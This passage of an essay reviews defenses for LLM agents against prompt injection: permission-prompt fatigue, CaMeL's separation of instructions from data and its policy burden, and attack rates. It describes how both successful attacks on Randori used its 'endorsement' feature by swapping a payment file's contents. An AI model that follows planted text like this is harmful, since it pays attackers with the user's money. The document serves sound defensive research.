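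Many people don't read permission prompts carefully. In a small study in *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 13 of 16 participants said they chose "Always Allow" to dismiss prompts, and only three read them carefully. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that the user's review had contributed to 105 of them. Some users had turned off the prompts to avoid hundreds per session. Others saw a command that looked routine but ran a script whose contents the prompt didn't show. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue or habit instead of growing trust. An agent could infer the wrong preferences from such approvals.

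Careful reading would not always be enough either. A user who sees a refund request with a plausible name and amount knows no more than the assistant does about whether the department head approved it.

Software can at least require fewer approvals. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) reports that agents needed 1.5 to 2.6 times fewer approvals, for the same rate of completed tasks, when they tracked the source of data and requested approval only for actions that broke a policy. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes other ways to reduce approvals. Some programming agents work freely inside a sandbox, a closed-off part of the computer, and request approval only before reaching outside it. Others have the user approve a whole plan. Plan approval could suit CaMeL, since the user would see the plan before any outsider's text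 could affect it.

### Whether these results favor the channel view

The results confirm the channel view's prediction that enforced separation protects even a gullible model from planted commands. Attacks on GPT-4.1 succeeded 36.1 percent of the time without CaMeL and 0.5 percent with CaMeL in each agent, though nobody had improved the model's judgment.

But a remedy can work without revealing the cause, as when a gullible clerk loses access to the cash. CaMeL doesn't let the model that reads the email decide which actions to take, so it would work equally well whether that model had misidentified the outsider's words as the user's or had identified them correctly and followed them anyway.

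Besides separating instructions from data, CaMeL turns the user's request into a plan that lists the permitted actions, which is a way of enforcing what she has delegated. Supporters of the judgment view can therefore claim part of its success.

An experiment could try to distinguish the effect of separating text from that of limiting authority by giving an ordinary agent only the tools its task needs, while still giving it all text in one stream. AgentDojo includes such a defense, called tool filtering, and Peters-Gill and colleagues note that CaMeL is substantially more secure than it. So CaMeL's advantage can't come only from removing unnecessary tools. But CaMeL's plan also determines the order of the calls and some of their contents, which limits the agent's authority further, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of separating text.

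### Who writes the rules

Somebody still has to decide whether an emailed approval is good enough evidence for a refund. In CaMeL, that decision is part of a policy, a small program that somebody has to write and keep up to date. Debenedetti and colleagues acknowledge that this burden falls on users. This worries Willison, who still has trouble with such rules himself after two decades in application security.

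The experiment on excessive actions lends some support to his concern. In its first randomized sample of 94 people, those who wrote their own policies blocked 25 percentage points less of the agent's overreach than those who approved actions step by step. The policy group had only 16 people, so the true difference could be anywhere from about 10 to 40 points. A company's security staff might write better policies than its users, but they wouldn't know what each user wanted to delegate.

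Whoever writes a policy for emailed approvals chooses *p*, the probability of paying a claim that the assistant can't check, once for all such claims. No attacker is involved at that point, so nobody can influence the choice with a story about a colleague stranded at an airport. But if a colleague really is stranded, the policy will have no exception for that case unless its author thought of one.

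Randori leaves some of this judgment to a model. Before seeing any outside text, its planner can decide that the program should trust a particular piece of that text, which Garby and colleagues call endorsement. Removing this option lowered the share of ordinary tasks completed from 75.0 to 62.5 percent with the model Qwen3.7-plus and from 64.6 to 54.2 percent with MiMo-v2.5. Some tasks, such as paying a bill according to a file, became impossible.

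Both successful attacks on Randori used endorsement. The user had asked the agent to pay as a file instructed, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents with his own payment request. Blocking endorsement stopped the attack, but it would also have stopped the agent from paying a genuine bill. Garby and colleagues acknowledge that their proof does not rule out a planner that endorses untrusted text too freely.
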